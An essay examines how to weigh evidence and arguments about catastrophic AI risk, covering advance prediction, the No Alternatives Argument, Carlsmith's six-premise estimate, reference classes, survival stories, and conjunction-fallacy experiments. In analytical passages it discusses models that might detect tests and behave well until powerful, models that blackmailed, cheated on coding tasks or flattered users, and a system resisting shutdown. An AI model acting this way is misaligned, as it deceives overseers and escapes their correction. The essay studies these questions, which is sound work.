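The date on which a theory was written down matters because it can indicate how many other theories the theorist would have been willing to propose. It does not change the probability that the theory gives to a result. Suppose four experiments can each come out in two ways, which makes sixteen possible patterns. Someone with no understanding of the subject who names one pattern in advance will be right one time in sixteen. If someone who understands the subject would be right 80 per cent of the time, a correct prediction is 12.8 times as probable from them. But anyone can write a story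 that fits the pattern once they have seen it, so we then learn almost nothing from a good fit about whether the writer understands the subject.

Advance prediction therefore supports a theory only because it suggests that the theorist did not tailor the theory to the result. A theory invented after the result was known can still be right, and if it leaves no room for adjustment, the date hardly matters. The philosopher Deborah Mayo makes the related point that the same evidence may test one hypothesis severely and another hardly at all.

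An advance prediction also gives a story little support if the result was already familiar. Some people credit early writers on AI risk with foreseeing that systems would follow the letter of their instructions in unwanted ways. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that engineers had reported this long before. In 1998, for instance, two researchers described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because they had rewarded it for riding towards a goal but had not punished it for riding away.

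A better prediction of the strategic story is that capable models would learn to tell tests from real use. Models can now do this fairly well when asked. But a dependable system would probably learn it too, since the ability comes from knowing a lot about the world and noticing details. The stories differ almost entirely over what the system does with this knowledge, and their predictions about that still differ mostly in cases nobody has observed.

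### When nobody has found an alternative

Physicists can't yet test string theory, because its distinctive predictions concern energies far higher than present experiments can reach. Some trust it anyway, partly because nobody has found an alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) try to prove that failing to find an alternative can be a legitimate reason for confidence in a theory.

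String theory makes no predictions about how physicists spend their time, so the failed search for alternatives can't support it directly. The argument links the two through the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them. An alternative must meet the same theoretical constraints, agree with the existing data and predict something different for future experiments.

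The argument then runs as follows. A search is more likely to fail if there are few alternatives than if there are many, so a failure makes it more probable that there are few. Scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from several that fit, so the fewer alternatives there are, the more probable it is that the theory they have is right. Two assumptions about independence complete the model. Once we know how many alternatives exist, the failed search tells us nothing more about the theory, and the number of alternatives does not depend on how hard the problem is. Let F be the failed search and T the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations. Then:

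P(T|F) > P(T)

The result holds even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided we aren't certain that there are. T is a claim about observations, not truth, because anyone can construct endless theories that make the same predictions as a given one. *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version that drops the second independence assumption.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have few alternatives or many, and has an 80 per cent chance of being right if there are few and a 20 per cent chance if there are many. Its overall chance of being right is then 50 per cent. Suppose also that a search for alternatives fails 90 per cent of the time if there are few and 30 per cent of the time if there are many. A failed search raises the probability that there are few from 50 to 75 per cent, and the probability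 that the theory is right from 50 to 65 per cent.

If the problem is instead so hard that a search fails 95 per cent of the time when there are few alternatives and 90 per cent of the time when there are many, the theory's probability rises only to about 51 per cent. If we consider the easier and harder kinds of problem equally likely, a failure raises the theory's probability from 50 to 56 per cent, but it raises the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 61 per cent. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. Scientists may have found no alternative because the problem is too hard for them, and the failure may support that explanation more than it supports the theory.

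Menon (2018) argues in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* that the theorem shows a theory's probability rises but doesn't guarantee more than a negligible rise, and physicists who want to rely on an untested theory need a substantial one. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replies that a substantial rise needs only prior probabilities that are plausible in a successful research field. This may help string theorists, but it is much less useful for predicting the behaviour of machines more capable than any that exist, because nobody can yet say whether the field making those predictions is successful.

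Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, disputes the inference that a theory is more probable because it has few alternatives. He says scientists don't draw theories like lottery tickets, so the number of alternatives has no obvious bearing on whether the chosen theory is true. To justify the inference, we would have to treat all possible theories as equally probable, including ones nobody has thought of, or trust the theory because scientists chose it. An empiricist, who thinks that only observations within a theory's subject matter can confirm it, has no reason to do either.

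He also offers a counterexample with ten hypotheses, each at 10 per cent. Five imply a background claim and the other five imply that it is false. When scientists rule out one of the first five, the background claim becomes less probable, so he argues that the remaining four should fall to about 9.9 per cent each, despite having fewer competitors, while the other five rise to about 12.3 per cent. But these figures add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, because the calculation counts the same discovery twice. Ordinary conditioning already allows for the drop in the background claim's probability, and it puts all nine at 11.1 per cent. The example would work better if the evidence that eliminated the first hypothesis also counted directly against the other four that imply the background claim. That happens often enough that his main objection still holds.

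We can't use the No Alternatives Argument to choose between the dependable and strategic stories, because each is an alternative to the other. It might apply to a narrower claim, for example that only deliberate deception could explain some odd pattern in a model's behaviour. Before giving much weight to the lack of another explanation, we would want to know how many people had looked for one, and for how long.

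### Alternatives nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford draws the opposite lesson from failed searches. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories very different from their own that the evidence of the time confirmed just as well. If this has happened throughout the history of science, our failure to think of an alternative is poor evidence that none exists. Lyons, in *A Historically Informed Modus Ponens Against Scientific Realism*, reads this as an argument from underdetermination that includes an induction from history, and contends that it does not succeed as it stands.

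If Stanford's argument works, it is a reason to give more probability to the catch-all, which covers the stories nobody has thought of. Suppose we give the catch-all 30 per cent and divide the remaining 70 between our two stories at the usual odds of 19 to 1. The dependable story then gets 66.5 per cent instead of 95, and the strategic story gets 3.5 instead of 5.

Whether the system has become more worrying depends on how much of the catch-all is dangerous. If a third of its probability belongs to dangerous possibilities, the total danger is 13.5 per cent, and most of that comes from stories nobody has told. If nearly all of it is harmless, the total danger may be lower than before. A large catch-all is as much of a problem for people who are confident of disaster, because they also have to take probability away from their favourite story and can't simply assume that the unknown possibilities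 will turn out badly.

### The charge that the case for doom is unfalsifiable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that machines far more capable than humans, if built with present training methods, would have preferences very unlike ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that the book offers parables instead of evidence. All three work on AI at the company Mechanize, and they open by remarking that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

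Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares ask for a theory that predicts something about present systems, not for proof from a machine that doesn't exist. Without such a theory, they say, the pair's case is "functionally unfalsifiable". They complain that whenever new evidence has seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair have replied that their theory allowed for it.

This complaint combines two charges. The first is that nobody can now test the central claim, which is true of every unverifiable argument and doesn't make the claim improbable. The second is that the theory's defenders adjust it to fit whatever happens. That would be a real fault, because present evidence gives almost no support to a story that allows every outcome. The defenders could not then cite troubling incidents in the theory's favour.

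Yudkowsky and Soares cite such incidents, including models that blackmailed people in experiments, cheated on coding tasks or flattered their users. They also say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train models to be friendly. This position can be consistent, though it may look as if they count only the evidence that suits them. Suppose the probability of a serious incident in a given year is 3 per cent if AI systems have alien preferences and 1 per cent if they don't. An incident then triples the odds in favour of alien preferences, while a year without one multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. Bad behaviour is therefore more informative than its absence, but quiet years still count against the theory. They would count more heavily if the theory made incidents likelier. With probabilities of 30 and 10 per cent, an incident would still triple the odds, but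 each quiet year would multiply them by about 0.78. A defender who cites the incidents as evidence should be willing to say roughly which set of probabilities applies.

Barnett and colleagues go further and claim the incidents support the opposite theory. They argue that people blackmail, cheat and flatter, so a theory of "human drives" explains the incidents better than a theory of alien drives. But humans do such varied things, from kindness to genocide, that it is hard to think of an incident this theory would rule out. By the standard Barnett and colleagues apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, the incidents give it little support either. We might also expect human-looking misbehaviour from an alien mind that had learned to imitate human writing. And the theory is not especially reassuring, since a single superintelligent human might also be a disaster, as one commenter on the essay pointed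 out.

Their best argument concerns a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The colleague might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. One could say that most of the possible goals behind sharing cookies are not generous, yet nobody would take the poisoning plot seriously without specific evidence. This exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about friendly models that most of the goals that could lead an AI to act nicely would end badly if it pursued them hard. We can't infer how probable these goals are by counting them unless we assume that each is equally likely.

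We dismiss the idea that the cookies are part of a poisoning plot because we already know a great deal about colleagues, and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no comparable experience of machines more capable than ourselves. The example therefore shows how much background knowledge matters, but it doesn't show that the suspicion about AI is implausible.

### The Ponzi scheme

Yudkowsky's *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a parable from early 2024, argued against this kind of reassurance well before the Mechanize essay. A spokesman for Bernie Bankman's investment company tells his audience to ignore theories and look at the facts. He says that everyone who withdrew their money after two years got back 144 per cent of it, so the next investors will too. An epistemologist replies that two theories explain the payments. Bankman may be investing well, or he may be running a Ponzi scheme,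 in which he pays earlier investors with money from later ones. No one has observed whether he is honest, and predicting future payments from past ones requires a theory either way.

The spokesman then complains that the fraud theory is unfalsifiable, because the epistemologist can't say when the company will collapse. Yudkowsky answers that one toss of a coin has an even chance of refuting the claim that it always lands heads, and no chance of refuting the claim that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe the first claim. We can also expect someone running towards a cliff to fall without knowing how fast they are running. He is right that a theory can be easy to refute without being probable. But if a theory leaves the date open, each year in which nothing happens makes it only slightly less probable, so critics can fairly ask how many such years it would take to change its defenders'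 minds.

The parable is persuasive partly because fraud fits the payments better than honesty does. Yudkowsky mentions that a reliable return of 20 per cent a year is very hard to achieve. Suppose an honest fund would return close to 20 per cent in one year out of five, while a fraudster, who can choose the figure, would report it in nine years out of ten. Three such years multiply the odds of fraud by 4.5³, or about 91, so someone who began at 99 to 1 in favour of honesty should now think fraud almost as likely as honesty. Here too a record can be suspicious because it is so good. But we know why frauds produce smooth returns, and investigators have seen many such frauds.

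Nobody has that kind of knowledge about scheming machines. Yudkowsky says that judging Bankman requires asking which sorts of creature are more common in our world. He also concedes that someone with no other data or model of the world should expect the payments to continue. The parable therefore refutes the claim that predicting a good record will continue requires no theory, but it doesn't show that the right theory of AI is the one that resembles fraud.

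It also matters whether anyone reasons like the spokesman. One reviewer of the parable searched for people who had made the spokesman's argument about AI in 2024 and found nobody. Barnett and colleagues come fairly close when they point out that millions of people use AI systems every day without catching them in a plot to kill everyone, but they also supply the theory that the parable requires. Developers train these systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a network so that its output comes closer to what they want. Barnett and colleagues argue that this procedure shapes every part of the network, much as learning shapes a brain, whereas evolution could act only on genes. They conclude that training should produce its target motives far more reliably than evolution did. They add that AI will probably pass through many intermediate levels of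 power, which will give developers time to find and correct faults.

A commenter replied that adjusting every number in a network is not the same as controlling what it learns, because developers choose the adjustments with a fairly simple rule and often don't understand the result. This disagreement is about how training works, so researchers can make some progress on it by studying existing systems. The second part of the theory is harder to check. It assumes that faults will become visible while people can still correct them, which would not hold for a system that behaved well only until it had enough power.

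## Judging plausibility from outside the argument

Bernie Bankman's investors could have ignored both the spokesman and the epistemologist and asked how often funds with such smooth returns had turned out to be frauds. The answer would have given them prior odds of fraud before they knew anything else about Bankman. This is the outside view, an estimate based on how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI mostly takes the inside view, which means working through the mechanism of the particular case.

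The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo used this distinction in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) to explain why plans so often go wrong. People tend to treat each problem as unique, so they base their forecasts on their own plans, neglect past statistics, and end up too optimistic.

In *McKinsey Quarterly*, Kahneman described being on a team that was writing a school curriculum. He asked a colleague how similar teams had fared, and the colleague estimated that 40 per cent had failed and that the work took seven to ten years. Kahneman admits that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards, but he thinks it gave the team a reasonable baseline, meaning the prediction to make if you know only what category a case belongs to.

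This kind of baseline provides the prior odds in Bayes' rule. If 40 per cent of such teams fail, the odds that a team will finish are 3 to 2. Suppose strong leadership is twice as common among teams that finish as among teams that fail. A team with a strong leader then has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance of finishing. But if the colleague had considered only teams with strong leaders, his figure would already include this advantage, and doubling the odds would count it twice.

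Planners now use the method routinely. Collins reports in *The outside view* that forecasters typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51 per cent, and that planners used a database of earlier projects to adjust their cost estimates for London's Crossrail. According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association recommends the method for non-routine projects, so it can help with unusual cases. But planners can still compare an unusual railway with other railways, and it is much less clear what advanced AI should be compared with.

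### Which cases count as similar

An outside view is based on how often something happens in a set of cases, called a reference class. Advanced AI belongs to several of these classes. It is a new technology, and the warnings about it are part of a long series of predictions of doom. If it becomes more capable than we are, its arrival will also resemble that of a more capable species.

The species counts in the following table come from a comparison that Carlsmith discusses, and the other counts are invented. The estimates use Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every possible frequency was equally likely before anyone counted. If something happened in *s* of *n* cases, the rule estimates the probability that it will happen in the next case as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so a thousand harmless cases do not reduce the estimated probability of harm to zero.

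| Reference class | Cases that ended in disaster | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major new technologies | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Predictions that humanity would end | 0 of 50 | 1.9% |
| A more capable species arrives: humans and chimpanzees | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| The same, adding chimpanzees and mice | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The highest estimate is more than six hundred times the lowest. Some people argue that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice, and adding that case lowers the estimate from 67 to 50 per cent. Carlsmith also points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control many aspects of how they build AI.

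The other reference classes have faults too. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, while a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to stop it. If he is right, the record of technologies without goals tells us little about a technology that has them. The list of predictions that humanity would end has the same weakness as the collider's safety record, because people could survive to record only the predictions that failed. Some of those predictions may also have failed because people heeded them. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further and be used more by 2021 than they actually were.

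Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect other interpretations of probability besides the frequency one, to which many think it is limited. These include the interpretation of probability as a degree of belief, so we can't escape the problem by saying that our estimate for AI is just a personal judgement.

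The reference class problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. An insurer with thousands of drivers can see which ways of grouping them led to accurate forecasts. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem across many predictions, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of machines more capable than humans would be an individual case.

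### A term that covers too much

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, recommends that people stop using the term. He was once enthusiastic about it, but later noticed that people used it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounded like science fiction. His lists of things people called outside views and inside views both included the same well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive.

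Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods has its uses, but he objects to treating the evidence for reference classes as support for the others. Researchers have good evidence that reference classes improve some forecasts, but it doesn't support a feeling that AI risk is too weird to be true. When someone tells him that a claim is unlikely on the outside view, he asks what they mean, because they may have a reference class and data or only that feeling. He guesses that about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class.

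Kokotajlo also quotes someone who said that, because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly surpass humans, we must rely on outside views to understand it. He thinks this is backwards, since outside views would work far better if we had seen many such events. The term "outside view" is still useful in its original sense, but anyone who uses it should be able to name the reference class, say how many cases it contains, and explain why AI belongs in it.

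### The discount for long arguments

A reader who can't decide which class AI belongs to might instead consider how many steps the argument about it has. Arguments with many steps often go wrong somewhere, even when each step looks good. If an argument has six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. For the whole argument to be more likely right than wrong, the chance of each step being right must average about 89 per cent.

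Carlsmith used this arithmetic to reach his estimate of about 5 per cent, with the following probabilities for his six premises.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can build the relevant systems by 2070 | 65% | Progress may be slower |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the work instead |
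| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | Ordinary testing may reveal many of the problems |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may prompt people to act in time |
| Humanity permanently loses control | 40% | People may still contain the damage |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems may create a good future anyway |

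Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises. He doesn't treat the result as precise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

Yudkowsky objects that anyone can push an estimate down by splitting a claim into enough stages, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The multiplication is correct, so the fault must lie in the probabilities people multiply or in the routes they leave out. Carlsmith discusses three ways such errors could arise.

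When people estimate the chance of each premise in an argument, they may fail to assume that the earlier premises are true. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of four premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true in the hard case and a 30 per cent chance in the easy case. Each premise then has a 60 per cent chance on its own, and 0.6⁴ is about 13 per cent. But if the first premise is true, we are probably in the hard case, so the chance of the second rises to 75 per cent. By the same reasoning, the third has an 84 per cent chance and the fourth about 88. Multiplying these by the first premise's 60 per cent gives about 33 per cent, more than two and a half times the estimate that treated the premises as independent.

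People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose a claim is 90 per cent likely, and someone divides it into ten stages but never goes above 95 per cent for any of them. Their overall estimate cannot exceed 60 per cent, or 36 per cent with twenty stages. To reach the right answer with ten stages, they would have to average about 99 per cent, which feels like overconfidence even though it is correct here.

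Finally, the conclusion may be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith's product leaves out such routes, so he regards it as a lower bound on the risk of this kind of catastrophe.

The number of steps still matters despite these problems. Carlsmith replies that an argument reduced to one or two premises may only hide how many things must happen for its conclusion to be true. Some events do require many things to happen. It helps to ask whether each stage is necessary and how likely it would be if all the earlier stages had already happened.

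The opposite mistake is just as easy. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how someone can overestimate the probability of an event by listing many separate ways it could happen and adding up their probabilities. If there are twenty mutually exclusive routes to a disaster, each with a probability of 0.5 per cent, the total is 10 per cent. Someone who is reluctant to put any route below 3 per cent will get 60 per cent. According to the post, people seldom do this sum explicitly. They more often call the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

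### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive instead of how AI might destroy it. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

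Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has an 80 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Cappelen and colleagues hope to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic who only criticises arguments for disaster can seem to be defending the normal course of events. But a sceptic who has to explain how we will survive finds difficulties with each answer. Companies are putting enormous talent and money into AI, which makes a scientific barrier less likely. A ban would require rivals to stop racing. Powerful systems might compete with us for resources or resist our control, and human overseers and off switches sometimes fail.

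They calculate the chance of destruction for several imaginary people. An optimist who gives each way of surviving a 90 per cent chance gets 0.01 per cent, a moderate who gives each 50 per cent gets 6.25 per cent, and a pessimist who gives each 10 per cent gets about 66 per cent. They say that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but that is the ratio between the two chances of destruction. The chances of survival, 99.99 and 34 per cent, differ by a factor of about three.

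These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. His argument stops in 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and stress that small risks accumulate. A risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 5 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a thousand. They also count a drastic fall in population or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive.

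Even if everyone agreed on the period and the outcome, how they divided the question could still determine the answer. For example, someone who has no idea what to say about AI might answer 50 per cent to every question.

| How they divide the question | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They don't divide it | 50% |
| Six premises must all be true for a catastrophe | 1.6% |
| Four safeguards must all fail for a catastrophe | 6.25% |
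| Three conditions must all hold for survival | 87.5% |

The three conditions in the last row might be that researchers learn to control powerful AI, that every developer uses the method, and that it keeps working. Each of these divisions is legitimate, but the person's answers contradict one another. If they believe that a catastrophe is 50 per cent likely, they must give the six premises an average of about 89 per cent, and each of the four safeguards about an 84 per cent chance of failing. It's therefore worth dividing a question in more than one way and revising the answers until they agree. Carlsmith tried this with a three-premise version of his argument. He gave the premises probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again came to about 5 per cent, but he doubted that the check removed much bias because he was so used to thinking in terms of the original six.

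Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, replies to Cappelen and colleagues that they may have overlooked important ways humanity could survive. For example, many powerful AI systems might exist outside human control, and each might stop the others from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility and classed it as an extreme case of oversight. Dung answers that putting a possibility in a category doesn't help if nobody considered it when estimating that category's probability. For the same reason, he says, adding a category for "all other ways of surviving" doesn't solve the problem.

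Dung concludes that listing ways to survive gives an upper bound on the danger and listing ways to be destroyed gives a lower bound, because each list omits some. He recommends doing both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a good check, but the bounds allow only for omissions, not for mistaken probabilities. If Carlsmith's third premise deserves 10 per cent instead of 40, his overall estimate falls from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, so the original may have been too high even though he left out some routes to disaster.

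Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate's figure of 6.25 per cent is too low because the safeguards depend on one another. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which would work only if that AI had acceptable goals. If half of our possible oversight methods depend on this, then once we have failed to give AI acceptable goals, oversight has only a 25 per cent chance of working, and the danger rises to about 9.4 per cent. If some other methods depend on a ban, it rises to 10.4 per cent. The formula that Cappelen and colleagues use already allows for dependence, since each probability is conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. But Grossi's example shows how easily someone can write down 50 per cent without taking those failures into account.

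Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Grossi suggests that after nuclear accidents, research funding dried up and the industry kept using older, less safe reactors. Similarly, if a ban on AI research eventually failed, people might be left with outdated methods for controlling any AI that someone built.

Grossi's estimate falls again when he includes the catch-all, the possible ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. If we give the catch-all a 50 per cent chance of saving us, the danger drops from 6.25 to about 3.1 per cent. If we then discover that it contains four separate ways of surviving and give each 50 per cent, the danger drops to 0.39 per cent. He concludes that no particular number or range for the catch-all is sensible. The fall to 0.39 comes partly from the mistake in the table, though, because someone who thinks there's an even chance that something unknown will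 save us needn't become more hopeful on learning that it could happen in four ways. But Grossi is right that we have no record to check the even chance against. People first developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first saw no use for the laser in telephones.

### Arguments from a worried community

An outside view can also consider who produced the arguments. Carlsmith reports that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he is too, since he chose to write his report and to work on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. He expects that this selection has distorted his thinking in ways that are hard to correct.

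Such a community can mislead its members even if everyone in it is honest. Suppose there are twenty good arguments that AI is dangerous and twenty equally good ones that it isn't. Researchers who are worried about AI spend most of their time looking for the first kind, so they find sixteen of those and only four of the second, and they publish them all. A reader who weighs the twenty published arguments will think the case for danger is four times as strong as the case against, although the two are equal. These researchers mislead the reader only because they looked harder for one kind of argument, whereas the speaker in the earlier calculation tried ten arguments and hid the failures.

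It is hard to know how much to correct for this selection effect. People who study a danger and find it real are more likely to keep studying it, so a worried community would form around a real threat as well as an imaginary one. Selection also works in the other direction, because AI companies employ people who are willing to build AI. Kokotajlo criticises people who correct for one bias by moving their estimate by an amount that feels right, without considering biases that point the other way. His example is someone who moves their forecast for advanced AI later than the arguments suggest because their community attracts people who expect it soon.

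A reader who can check an argument's steps has less need to ask who found it, because whether a step is sound doesn't depend on who wrote it. But checking the published arguments can't reveal those that nobody looked for. The best way to find them is to have capable people search for them, and a community that has worked mostly on one side is unlikely to have already found the best arguments on the other.

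Carlsmith also doubts his scenario because it feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that most such visions of the future turn out to be wrong, often for reasons their authors never considered. He tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities. The second also applies to detailed stories in which developers notice each fault in time and everything goes well.

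### When the case is new

The outside view works best on the parts of the problem that involve events we have seen many times. We can count how often large projects finish late or how often companies release products with known faults. Such counts could correct someone who assumed that developers would finish their safety work on schedule. They are much less useful for judging whether a machine more capable than any human would seek power.

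We could try to combine the reference classes, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose the comparison with new technologies gives a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster and the comparison with a more capable species gives 50 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the species comparison is right gets 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 5.1 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred gets about 0.6 per cent. Almost all of the difference comes from the weight they give the species comparison, and they can't settle that weight by counting more technologies. They have to ask whether future systems will have their own goals and how much control people will have over those goals, which takes them back to the inside view.

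The odds between the dependable and strategic stories about a single tested system seem easier to estimate, because developers have already released many systems that passed their tests. If one in twenty of them had later proved strategic, that would justify odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the dependable story. But we would have to know how each system turned out, and we would wrongly count a strategic system that was still waiting for its chance as dependable. Most of the earlier systems would also be weaker, and might have been less able to recognise a test. A long record of good behaviour by earlier models therefore supports the dependable story only to the extent that we would have detected strategic models by now and that the next model resembles the previous ones.

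## Experiments on how stories and arguments change probability judgments

Carlsmith distrusted his own scenario partly because it was so specific. But psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more probable than a vaguer one that includes it as one possibility.

In July 1982, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because relations could be suspended with or without an invasion. Yet the average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few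 high answers) was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the suspension with the invasion.

Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They also found it in an experiment with 245 Canadian students. One group put the chance of a North American flood that drowned more than a thousand people at 2.2 per cent, while another group put the chance of such a flood following a Californian earthquake at 3.1 per cent.

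We can defend the forecasters up to a point. Each of them saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may also have learned of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. If so, their estimate was reasonable and the other group's was too low. A reader who hears the strategic story for the first time can learn something in the same way.

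This defence doesn't work when the same person sees both possibilities. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight per cent chose the second answer. Students made the same mistake when betting, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the word "probable". In one experiment they could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but it looks more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

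A motive makes a story particularly convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank the possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman once convicted of smuggling. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure was 50 per cent when the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police.

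Arguments about AI often include a motive too. The claim that a system will resist being switched off becomes more believable when someone adds that it couldn't pursue its goal once it was off. A reader who hadn't thought of this may be right to raise their estimate that the system will resist. But it can't be more likely that the system will resist for this reason than that it will resist at all. The same applies to a reassuring story in which developers fix a fault because customers complain.

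People make fewer of these mistakes when they count cases. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many supposed biases disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts his dispute with the two researchers, whose own results partly support him. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in the health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had one and were over 55. Sixty-five per cent of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. There are no past arrivals of superhuman machines to count, but someone estimating the danger can still ask in how many of 100 imagined futures each event occurs.

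### Imagining and explaining an event

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's results over the season. Asking students to explain the event as well as imagine it made little difference to their answers. Carroll interprets the findings to mean that people judge an event to be more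 likely when it comes to mind more easily.

Other researchers have asked people to explain events they knew were hypothetical. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which participants read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide. They then thought the patient more likely to do it. Later experimenters found similar effects with elections, sports and people's predictions of how well they would solve anagrams. In one study, participants who had explained a theory about social behaviour remained more confident in it a week later.

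The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a different cause from Carroll's. He suggested that when we explain how something could be true, we temporarily assume that it is, see how well it accounts for the evidence, and then pay too little attention to the alternatives. Someone who does this with the strategic story will find that it fits the passed tests perfectly, but to work out the likelihood ratio they also need to consider how well the dependable story fits them.

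The order of evidence can have a similar effect. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that people acting as jurors tended to favour whichever side presented its evidence in the order of the story instead of witness by witness. Tešić and Hahn cite this work and Koehler's among the research showing that an explanation consistently makes people more confident in what it explains.

Explaining a different outcome as well can remove the effect. Earlier researchers had usually asked people to explain the opposite outcome, which left it unclear why this worked. People might have chosen a probability between those the two explanations suggested, or they might have become confused and chosen the middle of the scale. Hirt and Markman suspected that explaining a second outcome made people realise the event was hard to predict, which led them to think of still more possibilities.

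To find out, they used events with more than two possible outcomes. Their example is a pupil who moves from a special-education class to an ordinary one, and whose work may improve, get worse or stay the same. If people average the two outcomes they explain, those who explain an improvement and then no change should be more optimistic than those who explain a decline and then no change. If both groups consider all three outcomes, their predictions should be similar. In two experiments, explaining any second outcome removed the bias, even if it was not the opposite of the first, and participants seemed to have considered further possibilities by themselves. In a third experiment, the effect depended on whether the second outcome seemed plausible.

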